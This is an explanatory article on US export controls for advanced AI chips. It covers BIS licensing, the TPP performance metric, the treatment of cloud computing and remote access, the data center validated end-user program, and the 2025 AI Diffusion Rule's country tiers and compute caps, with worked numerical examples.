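# Validated end-user authorizations and the role of American cloud companies in other countries' AI computing

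## How does the United States control advanced chips in other countries?

The United States restricts foreign sales of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because the same chips have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies the restrictions. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. A company ordinarily needs a BIS license to send these chips to a restricted country or to a restricted buyer elsewhere. Since October 2024, BIS has also been able to approve the operator of a foreign data center in advance as a validated end user (VEU), which can then receive chips without a new license each time. A few American cloud companies own data centers all over the world, so it matters who decides what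 computing another country gets.

### What the chips do and who owns them

An AI model is a program made up of a very long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. An AI chip performs enormous numbers of these operations at once. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, describes how developers use that capacity to train a model. The model's outputs are largely meaningless at first. Developers feed large quantities of data through it while an optimization algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, called "weights", until the outputs improve.

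Training the largest models takes far more computation than a single chip can provide, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year. The number of chips therefore matters to regulators, as well as how advanced each chip is. A few dozen advanced chips in a university laboratory pose a much smaller problem than a data center containing tens of thousands.

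Most users of these chips rent them. The law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Exporting into the Cloud* that renting makes commercial sense because a buyer pays the full price of a server that may sit idle, while a cloud company can keep its servers busy around the clock with users in every time zone. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. The owner of a rented chip and the person using it are often in different countries. Export law developed around goods that cross borders, and it has had trouble with this arrangement.

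### How the rules measure a chip

US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The formula, from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. The 2 is there because manufacturers by convention count each multiply-and-add as two operations. In practice one can take the speed on the datasheet and multiply it by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

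1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800

If a chip can compute at several bit lengths, the formula uses the highest result. Some chips run faster on "sparse" data, in which many entries are zero, but the formula excludes that extra speed.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the top controlled class if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from getting around the limit with many smaller chips.

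### The ordinary license

The exporter has to work out whether a shipment needs a license and, if it does, obtain one. In a letter to a company that had asked about cloud services, BIS (2009) described the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of the goods. The exporter can be a chip seller or a cloud company moving servers to its own data center abroad. Once the chips are abroad, a foreign reseller may also need a license to send them to another country (a "reexport") or to hand them to somebody else in the same country (an "in-country transfer").

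BIS reviews applications together with other agencies, its regular partners being the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The reviewers start from a published policy:

- Under a *presumption of approval*, they expect to grant the license unless something about the deal counts against it.
- Under a *presumption of denial*, they expect to refuse, and the applicant has to give them a reason to make an exception.
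- Under *case-by-case review*, they start with no lean either way.

None of these review policies settles an application in advance, but the choice among them makes a large difference. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, applicants must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delay, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Licensing figures therefore do not show the full effect of a presumption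 of denial, because they leave out the companies it deters from applying.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They restricted exports of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment to China and Macau. BIS said it was concerned that China would use the computing power to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and extend surveillance.

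Within a year, BIS had found that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. There was also credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. On October 17, 2023, BIS released revised rules, most of which took effect a month later. They introduced the TPP formula and extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese companies wherever they operate.

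BIS took the countries from lists it already kept for other purposes. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile proliferation concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. Many countries appear on more than one list. The 2023 rule required a license to send the most powerful data-center chips to any of the three groups, but exempted countries also in A:5 or A:6, two groups that get more favorable treatment under the EAR. BIS justified the wider requirement by the risk that chips sent to a country in D:1 or D:4 would be diverted to China.

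The other extension is the headquarters test, which requires a license anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS explained in 2023 that without the test, a Chinese company could set up a cloud business in an unrestricted country and keep training its models there.

For the most powerful data-center chips, the 2023 rule produced this pattern:

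| Destination | Recipient with no headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Recipient with headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 country or Macau | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5, A:5 and A:6 | License, presumption of approval | License, presumption of denial |
| Other foreign countries | No license under these controls | License, presumption of denial |

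The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test (the right-hand column) to a different part of the EAR, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), exporters began asking whether the test had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips. BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that the requirement had applied continuously since 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained that BIS's promise not to enforce the rule covered only controls based on destination, in deals that involved no company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

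Since the January 2026 change for the H200, a Chinese company can seek case-by-case review for H200s shipped from the United States to China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip.

The headquarters test also depends on what an exporter can find out about a buyer's ownership. In 2023 BIS made the new requirement apply only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company. It invited comments on how to define a headquarters and whether exporters could get the information they would need.

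### How US law applies to chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan manufacture the most advanced ones. A law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss many sales of these chips. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which makes a foreign-made chip subject to the EAR if it meets conditions on its manufacture, performance and destination.

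A chip meets the manufacturing condition if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or the plant's major equipment, is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American tools, so in practice nearly all advanced chips meet this condition. The chip must also be powerful enough to fall under the controls. Since 2023, the rule has applied to chips going to the restricted country groups, and to chips going anywhere in the world if the purchaser, intermediary, consignee or end user is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. For example, if a Taiwanese factory sells an AI chip to the Malaysian branch of a Chinese company, the sale needs a US license even though the chip never enters the United States.

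A factory making chips to a customer's design may not know how powerful the chips will be. BIS has therefore told manufacturers to treat an order as a warning sign if it comes from a company based in Macau or a D:5 country and is for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need). The manufacturer should then assume that the rule probably applies until it has established otherwise.

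### Why renting out computing was not an export

All of these controls apply to the movement of chips. Villasenor's *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* contrasts export control, which is mostly about whether something traveled from one place to another, with privacy and security law, which is mostly about access to data. When a customer in one country rents a chip in another, the chip does not move.

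In its letter of January 13, 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. It also concluded that the provider is not the exporter of any results the customer takes away and has no duty to ask about the customer's nationality. In 2011 the law firm Nixon Peabody noted in *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* that BIS's opinions up to then put the burden of compliance on the cloud user, not the provider.

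BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) restated the 2009 finding in a narrower case, in which foreign customers used an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS held that this involved no export of software. In a legal commentary the following month, DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it finished explaining how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad without export authorization.

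Neither opinion was written with AI in mind. The 2009 opinion dealt with storing data and running a customer's programs on spare capacity, but its reasoning applied equally well to a cluster of H100s. Once the headquarters test was in place, a Chinese company needed a license, which it would probably not get, to put 10,000 H100s in its own data center in Malaysia, but it could generally rent the same number in someone else's data center nearby. BIS knew of the problem by October 2023, when it asked cloud providers how they would recognize a customer who was training a large model with dangerous capabilities, and what further rules might be workable. BIS did not issue a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network, until November 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) judged that the rule materially narrows the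 old position without entirely overturning it.

Even under the 2009 opinion, the exemption had limits. An American provider still needed a license if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that its service would directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS also pointed out that if an export was conditioned on restrictions on who may use a computer, those restrictions can continue to apply after export, even when the owner uses the machine to provide an unregulated service. It made an exception for clouds in which nobody can tell which machine a given user is on. BIS could therefore influence rentals without regulating them directly, by attaching conditions to the export of the hardware. The January 2026 policy on the H200 does this by requiring the recipient to screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, and the applicant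 to list remote users located in China or seven other places, or owned by parties there.

In a data center, the operator carries out conditions like these every day. Under an ordinary license, BIS examines each transaction before the chips ship. Under data center VEU status, which BIS set out in the Federal Register (2024), the main review happens earlier and focuses on the operator. Exporters can then ship under one general authorization where they would otherwise have needed several individual licenses, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Within the conditions BIS sets, the operator chooses when to bring in chips and which customers can use them.

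## What must a data-center operator do to become a validated end user?

Under the October 2024 rule, an operator had to describe its premises, customers and suppliers to the US government in detail. Its own government had to give Washington assurances about the use of the chips, and four US departments then had to approve the application unanimously. There is no public record of any data center being approved through this process, and BIS may have ended the program in November 2026.

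### Which data centers and which goods

BIS built the scheme on its existing VEU program for named companies in China and India, which the October 2024 rule in the Federal Register renamed "General VEU". "Data Center VEU" was a second branch with its own conditions. It was open to data centers in any country where exports of the most powerful AI chips required a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. In late 2024 that meant mainly countries in groups D:1 and D:4, so an operator in Germany or Japan did not need the status.

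Besides chips, an approval could cover anything else on the Commerce Control List (BIS's list of controlled goods, software and technology) that required a license for the country in question and that a data center needed in order to run. BIS excluded the "600 series" of military items and anything it controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

### The application

Operators, or exporters acting on their behalf, applied by requesting an advisory opinion, the type of letter BIS had used to address cloud services in 2009 and 2014. Part of the application was the same for both branches of the program. The applicant described its ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and dealings with government or military organizations, and gave the address of every site. It listed each item it wanted, with the item's control number, performance and intended use. Someone with authority to bind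 the company signed a statement accepting the program's rules, including visits by US officials.

Data centers had to supply much more. The most intrusive requirement was probably the customer list, which had to include both current and potential customers unless a legal prohibition or comparable circumstance prevented it. US officials would therefore learn who was renting or considering renting computing in another country before any chips shipped under the program. BIS later narrowed this requirement. In a June 2026 copy of the application rules on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, it applies only to applicants for national VEU status, one of the two types that the AI Diffusion Rule created.

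The operator also had to explain its network, name its service providers and describe how it controlled employees' access to the building and to the machines. Its information security plan had to cover:

- cybersecurity, logging and monitoring
- the amount of computing that each end use required
- the standard setup of its cloud, and how it managed its tenants' identities and access, if it was a cloud provider
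- personnel security
- how it would identify, investigate and report incidents.

A data center's security staff would not ordinarily record the figures on computing, but these gave officials a baseline against which to compare later use. If an operator had said that a weather-forecasting customer needed 200 chips and the customer later used 2,000, they could ask why.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS said the supply-chain plan should keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors. The regulation itself is much broader. It requires a plan to keep all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data-center environment and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. It has no exception for equipment that poses no security risk, so on a literal reading it would apply even to a Chinese-made cooling unit. An operator that had bought Chinese network equipment might have had to replace it before applying.

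For the disclosure of ties to blacklisted parties, by contrast, BIS's explanation is broader than the regulation. The regulation names only the Entity List, of parties to which exports face special license requirements, and the Military End-User List, both kept by BIS. The explanation adds three Treasury Department sanctions lists and the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions. Since BIS could ask for further information during its review, a careful applicant would have checked its business partners against all of them.

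### Assurances from the host government

The next step required the operator's national government to act. BIS said the committee reviewing the application would consider whether the host country had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. To give them, an interested operator's government would "need to engage the Commerce and State Departments."

It is unclear how strictly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required assurances from the host government. In the press release announcing the program, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS wrote that the requirements "may include" them. The regulation's list of factors does not mention them explicitly, but it directs the committee to consider the country's own export controls and its support for multilateral export control regimes. BIS noted that these too might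 be a subject for assurances between governments.

So a host government could probably block an operator by declining to take part, but it could not approve one. The requirement also let Washington ask things of the government as well as the operator. A government with weak export controls might have had to choose between tightening them and leaving its data centers to rely on ordinary licenses.

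### Four departments and a unanimous vote

The End-User Review Committee decides on applications. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, as appropriate, other agencies. The committee considers the applicant's compliance record, relationships with US and foreign companies, technology plans and ability to prevent the misuse or diversion of computing. It can also have officials inspect the site before deciding.

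The Bureau of Industry and Security's published rule requires a unanimous committee vote to grant VEU status or add items to an existing authorization. *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires only a majority for removals. If only the four permanent departments vote, one can block a new operator and three can remove an existing one.

Authorizations cover specified items, so an operator that later wants a type of equipment outside its authorization needs all the departments to agree again. Any of them can refuse for reasons unrelated to the operator's conduct.

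A refusal triggered no new license requirement, and the operator's suppliers could still apply for ordinary licenses. By then, however, the operator had handed over its customer list and security plans.

### The approval letter and its conditions

If the committee agreed, BIS sent a letter naming the items the operator could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS intended to tailor the conditions to the risk in each case, so it published examples rather than a fixed list. The examples included physical and digital security measures, US inspections, and denying access to anyone working for an entity or country of concern, or for or on behalf of a party on the Entity List.

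The operator might also have to promise not to provide computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern. As with an ordinary license, BIS could attach this condition to the hardware even though it did not regulate the rental of computing power. The rule did not give a number for the threshold, so the US government could set a different one for each operator.

BIS also restricted where the chips could go. A company with General VEU status could use its goods in its own facility or one it effectively controlled, but the data center branch mentioned only the operator's own facility. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and needed separate permission to send them abroad. The authorization did not allow it to sell its old chips to a local university, for example.

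### Shipments, reports and inspections

Before the first shipment, BIS had to add the operator's name and locations to supplement no. 7 to part 748 of the EAR, the public list of validated end users. The exporter had to have the operator certify the end use and its own compliance with the program. The two companies also had to agree in writing on when the exporter would notify the operator of shipments, one at a time or in batches.

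The operator then reported to BIS twice a year, by July 15 for the first half and by January 15 for the second. As set out in the Federal Register, each report was to cover, as appropriate:

- the current inventory of items received under the authorization
- when each item arrived and who received it
- how the operator was using its computing capacity
- the current customers and what each was using.

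Companies that reexported goods to the data center from a third country filed their own half-yearly reports on quantities and values, which would let BIS compare the two sets of figures. US officials could also ask for records at any time and examine them on site. The operator had to tell BIS promptly about any material change to the information in its application.

### An invented operator

Suppose a company called Marlin Compute wants 8,000 H100s for a new data center in a D:4 country outside the arms-embargoed group. Neither Marlin nor its parent is Chinese.

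1. Marlin decides whether to apply at all. Its supplier could instead seek ordinary licenses, which would face a presumption of approval under the 2023 rule. Marlin expects deliveries over several years and prefers a single review. It also decides to replace the Chinese-made switches in its network.
2. The host government decides whether to give assurances. Its trade ministry contacts the Commerce and State Departments and agrees to cooperate on diversion cases. If it had declined, Marlin's application would probably have failed.
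3. Officials from the four US departments decide whether to approve Marlin. The Energy Department objects to a potential customer with ties to a company on the Entity List. This one objection is enough to stop the application.
4. Marlin decides to give up the customer. The Energy Department withdraws its objection and the committee votes unanimously in favor.
5. US officials decide on the conditions. The letter covers one site, lists the approved equipment and limits the computing that Marlin may sell to certain customers.
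6. Marlin decides whether it can run its business on those terms. It accepts, and BIS adds its name and address to the public list.
7. Marlin decides how many chips to order and when. The seller collects the certification, agrees on the notices and ships the first 2,000. No US official reviews this shipment separately.

From then on, Marlin chooses its customers within the letter's limits. To move 500 chips to a second building across town, it must ask the US government again, because the authorization covers only the first site. The host government has a much smaller role, since the rule does not entitle it to Marlin's half-yearly reports or give it a say in which of its own citizens and companies Marlin must turn away.

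### The 2025 security annex

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule split data center VEU status into universal and national versions, and BIS added security guidelines for both as supplement no. 10 to part 748. Under the October 2024 rule, an operator would have learned its exact obligations from its approval letter. The supplement put common requirements in the published regulations, so an operator could read them before deciding to apply.

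The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* first requires the operator to have either a track record of meeting established physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers or a credible plan to meet them. The operator must also comply with US export control law. The longer text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* adds respect for human rights, also shown by a track record or a credible plan. The October 2024 rule had no human rights test. Because a plan can replace a record, a new company could in principle qualify, though the cost of meeting the standards would be a greater burden on a small company.

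Companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave operators until January 15, 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the annex, which needed the most preparation. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in a client note on JD Supra, described those paragraphs as the baseline security obligations. BIS never enforced the rule, so neither date had its planned effect, but the annex was still in the regulations in August 2026.

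The 2025 rule also required applicants for national VEU status to be data-center operators that owned their advanced computing capacity, according to the Census Bureau bulletin *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. This makes sense given what operators must do under the program. One company may own a data center's building, another may own the chips inside it, and a third may rent the computing. The chips' owner receives the deliveries, can count the inventory and can cut off a customer, while the landlord may have no access to the machines and the tenant knows only about its own use.

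Because of the ownership requirement, a ministry or national laboratory that rents all its computing cannot hold validated end-user status itself. It depends on a company that can, and on the conditions that company has accepted from the U.S. government.

### Has BIS ever approved a data center?

No published notice of a data center approval has been found. When the program opened, supplement no. 7 listed eleven companies, ten in China and one in India, all with General VEU status. BIS invited data centers to apply immediately, but its paperwork estimate in the Federal Register assumed the rule would lead to only ten applications.

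The lack of a notice is fairly good evidence, because BIS had promised to identify each approved data center by name and location before the center received anything. It is not proof, because the 2024 list cannot show later additions and may not always have been complete. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had VEU authorization for its factory in Nanjing, yet TSMC is not on the October 2024 list.

Operators also had little time to apply under stable rules. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the original conditions after about three and a half months, and four months later BIS announced it would not enforce the new rule. A company considering an application in the summer of 2025 could not have been sure which conditions BIS would apply.

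It is uncertain whether the data center VEU program still exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and amended part 748, which contains the VEU program. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) says the new rule removed the data center framework altogether. BIS's summary does not say this, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule removed "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule but does not mention data center VEUs in its list of the main changes. Data center VEU status is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule would not necessarily abolish it, and BIS could have gone back to the October 2024 version. Gayed's account is more specific than the others, but an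 investment newsletter is weak authority for a point of law.

### The chip factories that lost their status

The Bureau of Industry and Security created the older branch of the program in June 2007. That October, the bureau's *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (2007) named companies in China that could receive specified goods. Companies in China could use the goods only for civilian purposes, while those in India could also use them for military ones. Reexporters filed reports once a year, under lighter rules than those later set for data centers.

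Most of the authorizations on the 2024 list cover particular types of equipment, software or technology. Those of the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix were far broader. Samsung's factory in Xi'an could receive everything subject to the EAR that it needed to make NAND memory, which is used for storage, except extreme ultraviolet equipment (which prints the finest features on chips) and the associated parts, software and technology. SK hynix's factory in Wuxi had the same permission for DRAM, the working memory of computers. BIS had also exempted both from some of its restrictions on supplying chip factories in China. It last amended the two authorizations on October 17, 2023, the day it released its tougher chip controls. For these companies, VEU status was a way to keep operating in China as the general rules became stricter.

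In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed some companies from the validated end-user program as part of a wider tightening of the controls on China. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on September 2, ended the authorizations of Samsung, SK hynix and Intel's former factory in Dalian on December 31. TSMC also lost its authorization for Nanjing, though the revocation rule does not name the company.

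Ordinary licensing replaced the three listed authorizations. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) reported BIS's estimate that suppliers would file about 1,000 additional license applications a year, which is more than 300, or nearly one a day, for each factory. Around the end of 2025, the US government granted Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC annual licenses for their Chinese factories. Deliveries could continue, but the companies now needed a new approval every year.

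Samsung had held its authorization since at least 2013, and it ended with 120 days' notice. The written rules make data center VEU status no more secure. Under the Federal Register text, every VEU authorization is "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation entirely or in part", and that provision lists no grounds and sets no notice period. An operator that lost its status would keep the chips already in its data center, but it could no longer count on being able to replace them or expand.

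The factories were in China, where Washington had been tightening its controls for three years, so a data center in a friendlier country might have less reason to fear a revocation. A revocation would also do it less harm, because under the 2023 policy an operator in a D:1 or D:4 country with no Chinese parent would go back to ordinary licenses with a presumption of approval. How much it lost would depend on whether BIS kept that policy.

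## How did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule treat American and foreign operators?

The AI Diffusion Rule treated data-center operators according to where they or their ultimate parent companies were headquartered. A company from the United States or one of 18 partner countries could apply for a single approval to build almost anywhere. A company from elsewhere needed a separate approval for each country it wanted to build in, each with a fixed cap on computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stood to gain because they were already very large, but American companies faced a limit that their French and Japanese competitors did not. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule.

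### Three groups of countries

The rule first required a license to send the most powerful data-center chips to any country in the world. BIS then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries:

- **Listed countries.** These were the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips for use there almost freely.
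- **Arms-embargoed countries (Group D:5) and Macau.** The existing presumption of denial continued.
- **Unlisted countries.** This group took in everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Buyers there could get chips up to various limits.

BIS said that governments in the first group had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and that local conditions had to encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its allies. It did not explain in the rule how it had judged individual countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that Poland and the three Baltic states were missing from the group despite their strong support for American security policy. CSIS suspected that the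 US government had also looked for export enforcement as strict as its own.

BIS justified controls on exports to friendly countries by arguing that every advanced chip or model sent abroad adds some risk of theft or diversion. It also saw drawbacks in keeping everything at home, since foreign companies might find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss, and American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead. BIS therefore focused on quantity. Its earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips away from China, while the new ones targeted clusters anywhere in the world that were large enough to train the most advanced models. A worldwide license requirement would also let officials see where the chips were going and who was using them.

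The rule controlled the largest models as well as the chips. BIS required a license to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them or an equally capable model was already openly available. A VEU of either new type needed BIS's permission to train such a model outside the listed countries, or to rent computing to a company from outside those countries to train one. Without that permission, an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could have run advanced models for customers and trained smaller ones there, but would have had to do its largest training runs in a listed country.

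### The routes to chips

BIS set its limits in TPP. Dividing a limit by the H100's 15,800 gives a rough number of chips.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for listed countries | Companies both located and headquartered in listed countries | None | No limit |
| Small-order exception | Almost any buyer with no headquarters or parent in D:5 or Macau | 26.9 million a year per buyer | 1,700 |
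| Ordinary license within the country allocation | Buyers without VEU status, sharing one allocation per unlisted country | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 |
| National VEU | One approved company in one country | 633 million, rising to 5,064 million | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal VEU | Approved companies headquartered in listed countries | A percentage of the company's own computing | Depends on the company |

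The *exception for listed countries* excluded every company whose parent was outside the 19 listed countries, while the older headquarters test excludes companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country. An Indian company, for example, could not have used the exception to fill a data center in Frankfurt. A buyer that did qualify had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders training the largest models. The seller had to send that certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

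BIS intended the *small-order exception* for quantities far below what the most advanced models require. The seller had to deal directly with the owner of the chips, and all the subsidiaries of one parent shared a single allowance. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, argued in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that the limit of 1,700 chips was more than research and small businesses usually need. They suggested a limit of about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect 1,700 chips for each. The exception loosened the rules for companies in much of the Middle East and Central Asia, which had needed a license for even one of these chips since 2023.

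Larger orders from buyers without VEU status needed an ordinary license and counted against the *country allocation*. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips reached 790 million TPP, and after that it would refuse. Chips no longer counted toward this total if they broke or their owner moved or resold them. Each application had to include a purchase order, so a company could not reserve part of the allocation without an actual sale.

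Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, that a single cloud company could have exhausted the allocation with a cluster of about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, an investment of roughly $1 billion. The allocation covers fewer GB300s than H100s because each GB300 has a higher TPP. A country would have had the same amount of computing with either chip, but it would have fallen further behind as the leading clusters grew.

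A government could get up to double its country's allocation, or about 99,800 H100s, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The State and Commerce Departments were to lead the talks on these assurances. BIS created a list for countries that had given them, but the list was empty when the rule came out.

BIS said the country allocations were meant to limit diversion and to encourage companies to meet the conditions for VEU status. The second reason helps explain why the allocations were so much smaller than the limits for companies with that status. BIS wanted large operators to accept its security requirements, and generous allocations for companies without VEU status would have weakened the incentive to do so.

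### The national VEU cap

The cap on a *national VEU* was to rise every quarter until the start of 2027. It began at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and was to reach about 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. It applied to all the advanced computing the company had installed in the country, so each figure includes the earlier ones.

BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would require and how quickly that size would grow. It then set the caps at a level it believed was about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind. It published the caps three years ahead so that companies could plan, and intended to review the caps for later years annually with the State, Energy and Defense Departments.

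From the second quarter of 2026, the cap for one national VEU was to rise by 791 million TPP each quarter, slightly more than the three-year allocation for all unapproved buyers in an unlisted country. A country could also have several national VEUs, each with its own cap. A country with three could have had 960,000 H100s in 2027 without using any of its country allocation. A government that wanted a lot of computing therefore had more to gain from getting operators approved than from doubling its allocation.

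The rule kept countries' chip allocations separate from validated end-user (VEU) authorizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company called ABC. While ABC had no VEU status, its licensed chips counted against the host country's allocation. Once it became a national VEU, it got its own allocation, and its new chips no longer counted against the country's. Chips going to universal VEUs did not count against the country's allocation either.

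### The limits on a universal VEU

A *universal VEU* could build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau under one approval. It had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data center, but it did not need to apply again for each country. BIS limited how the company could spread its computing:

- It could place no more than 25 percent of its total outside the listed countries.
- It could place no more than 7 percent in any one unlisted country.
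- If it was headquartered in the United States, it could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

The total included the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned anywhere in the world. Once a universal VEU reached a limit, it could therefore add chips in the restricted location only if it also added them elsewhere. At the 7 percent limit in Malaysia, for example, it would have had to install about 13 chips in other countries for every one it added there. At the 25 percent limit, it would have had to install three chips in listed countries for each one outside them.

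BIS did not explain how it chose the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits. They fit its general aim of keeping the largest clusters in places with a low risk of diversion while leaving American companies some room to build abroad. The 25 and 50 percent limits would have changed little at first. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis's data, estimated that more than half of AI data-center capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters was in the listed countries together. Patel and colleagues expected every major American hyperscaler to stay well within both limits for several years.

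The 7 percent limit is harder to justify. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought it would add little to national security, since the company already had to meet the security requirements and stay within the 25 percent limit. They would have let companies choose the countries. One possible defense is that the limit reduced what the United States could lose if a host government seized the data centers in its country, but BIS did not make that argument.

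The 7 percent limit was also the one most likely to affect American companies' plans. According to CSIS, Malaysia's data-center capacity was growing from about 100 megawatts in 2023 to a projected 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which CSIS expected to take it over the limit. Patel and colleagues thought Microsoft's plans in Malaysia would bring it up to the limit, so it could not have taken over much of the capacity that others had to give up.

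### An American company with 2 million chips

Suppose an American company with universal VEU status owns computing equal to 2 million H100s. It could place:

- 2,000,000 × 0.07 = 140,000 in one unlisted country
- 2,000,000 × 0.25 = 500,000 in all unlisted countries together
- 2,000,000 × 0.50 = 1,000,000 outside the United States, including the 500,000 above.

The operator would have to build in at least four unlisted countries to use its whole allowance of 500,000, because three countries filled to the maximum would hold only 420,000.

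In one of those countries, the company's 140,000 chips would be almost three times the 49,900 that all the unapproved buyers could share under the country allocation. Even if the government had given assurances and doubled the allocation, the company could have more than all of those buyers combined. A national VEU could have about 120,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2026, fewer than the American company, but its cap rose to 170,000 in the next quarter and was 320,000 by 2027, more than twice the American company's limit.

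The American company would need a larger fleet to overtake the 2027 cap:

fleet × 0.07 = 320,000

fleet = 320,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4.6 million H100s

The same calculation for other fleets shows how much depended on size:

| Company's total, in H100s | Limit in one unlisted country | Limit in all unlisted countries |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7,000 | 25,000 |
| 500,000 | 35,000 | 125,000 |
| 2 million | 140,000 | 500,000 |
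| 4.6 million | about 320,000 | 1.15 million |
| 10 million | 700,000 | 2.5 million |

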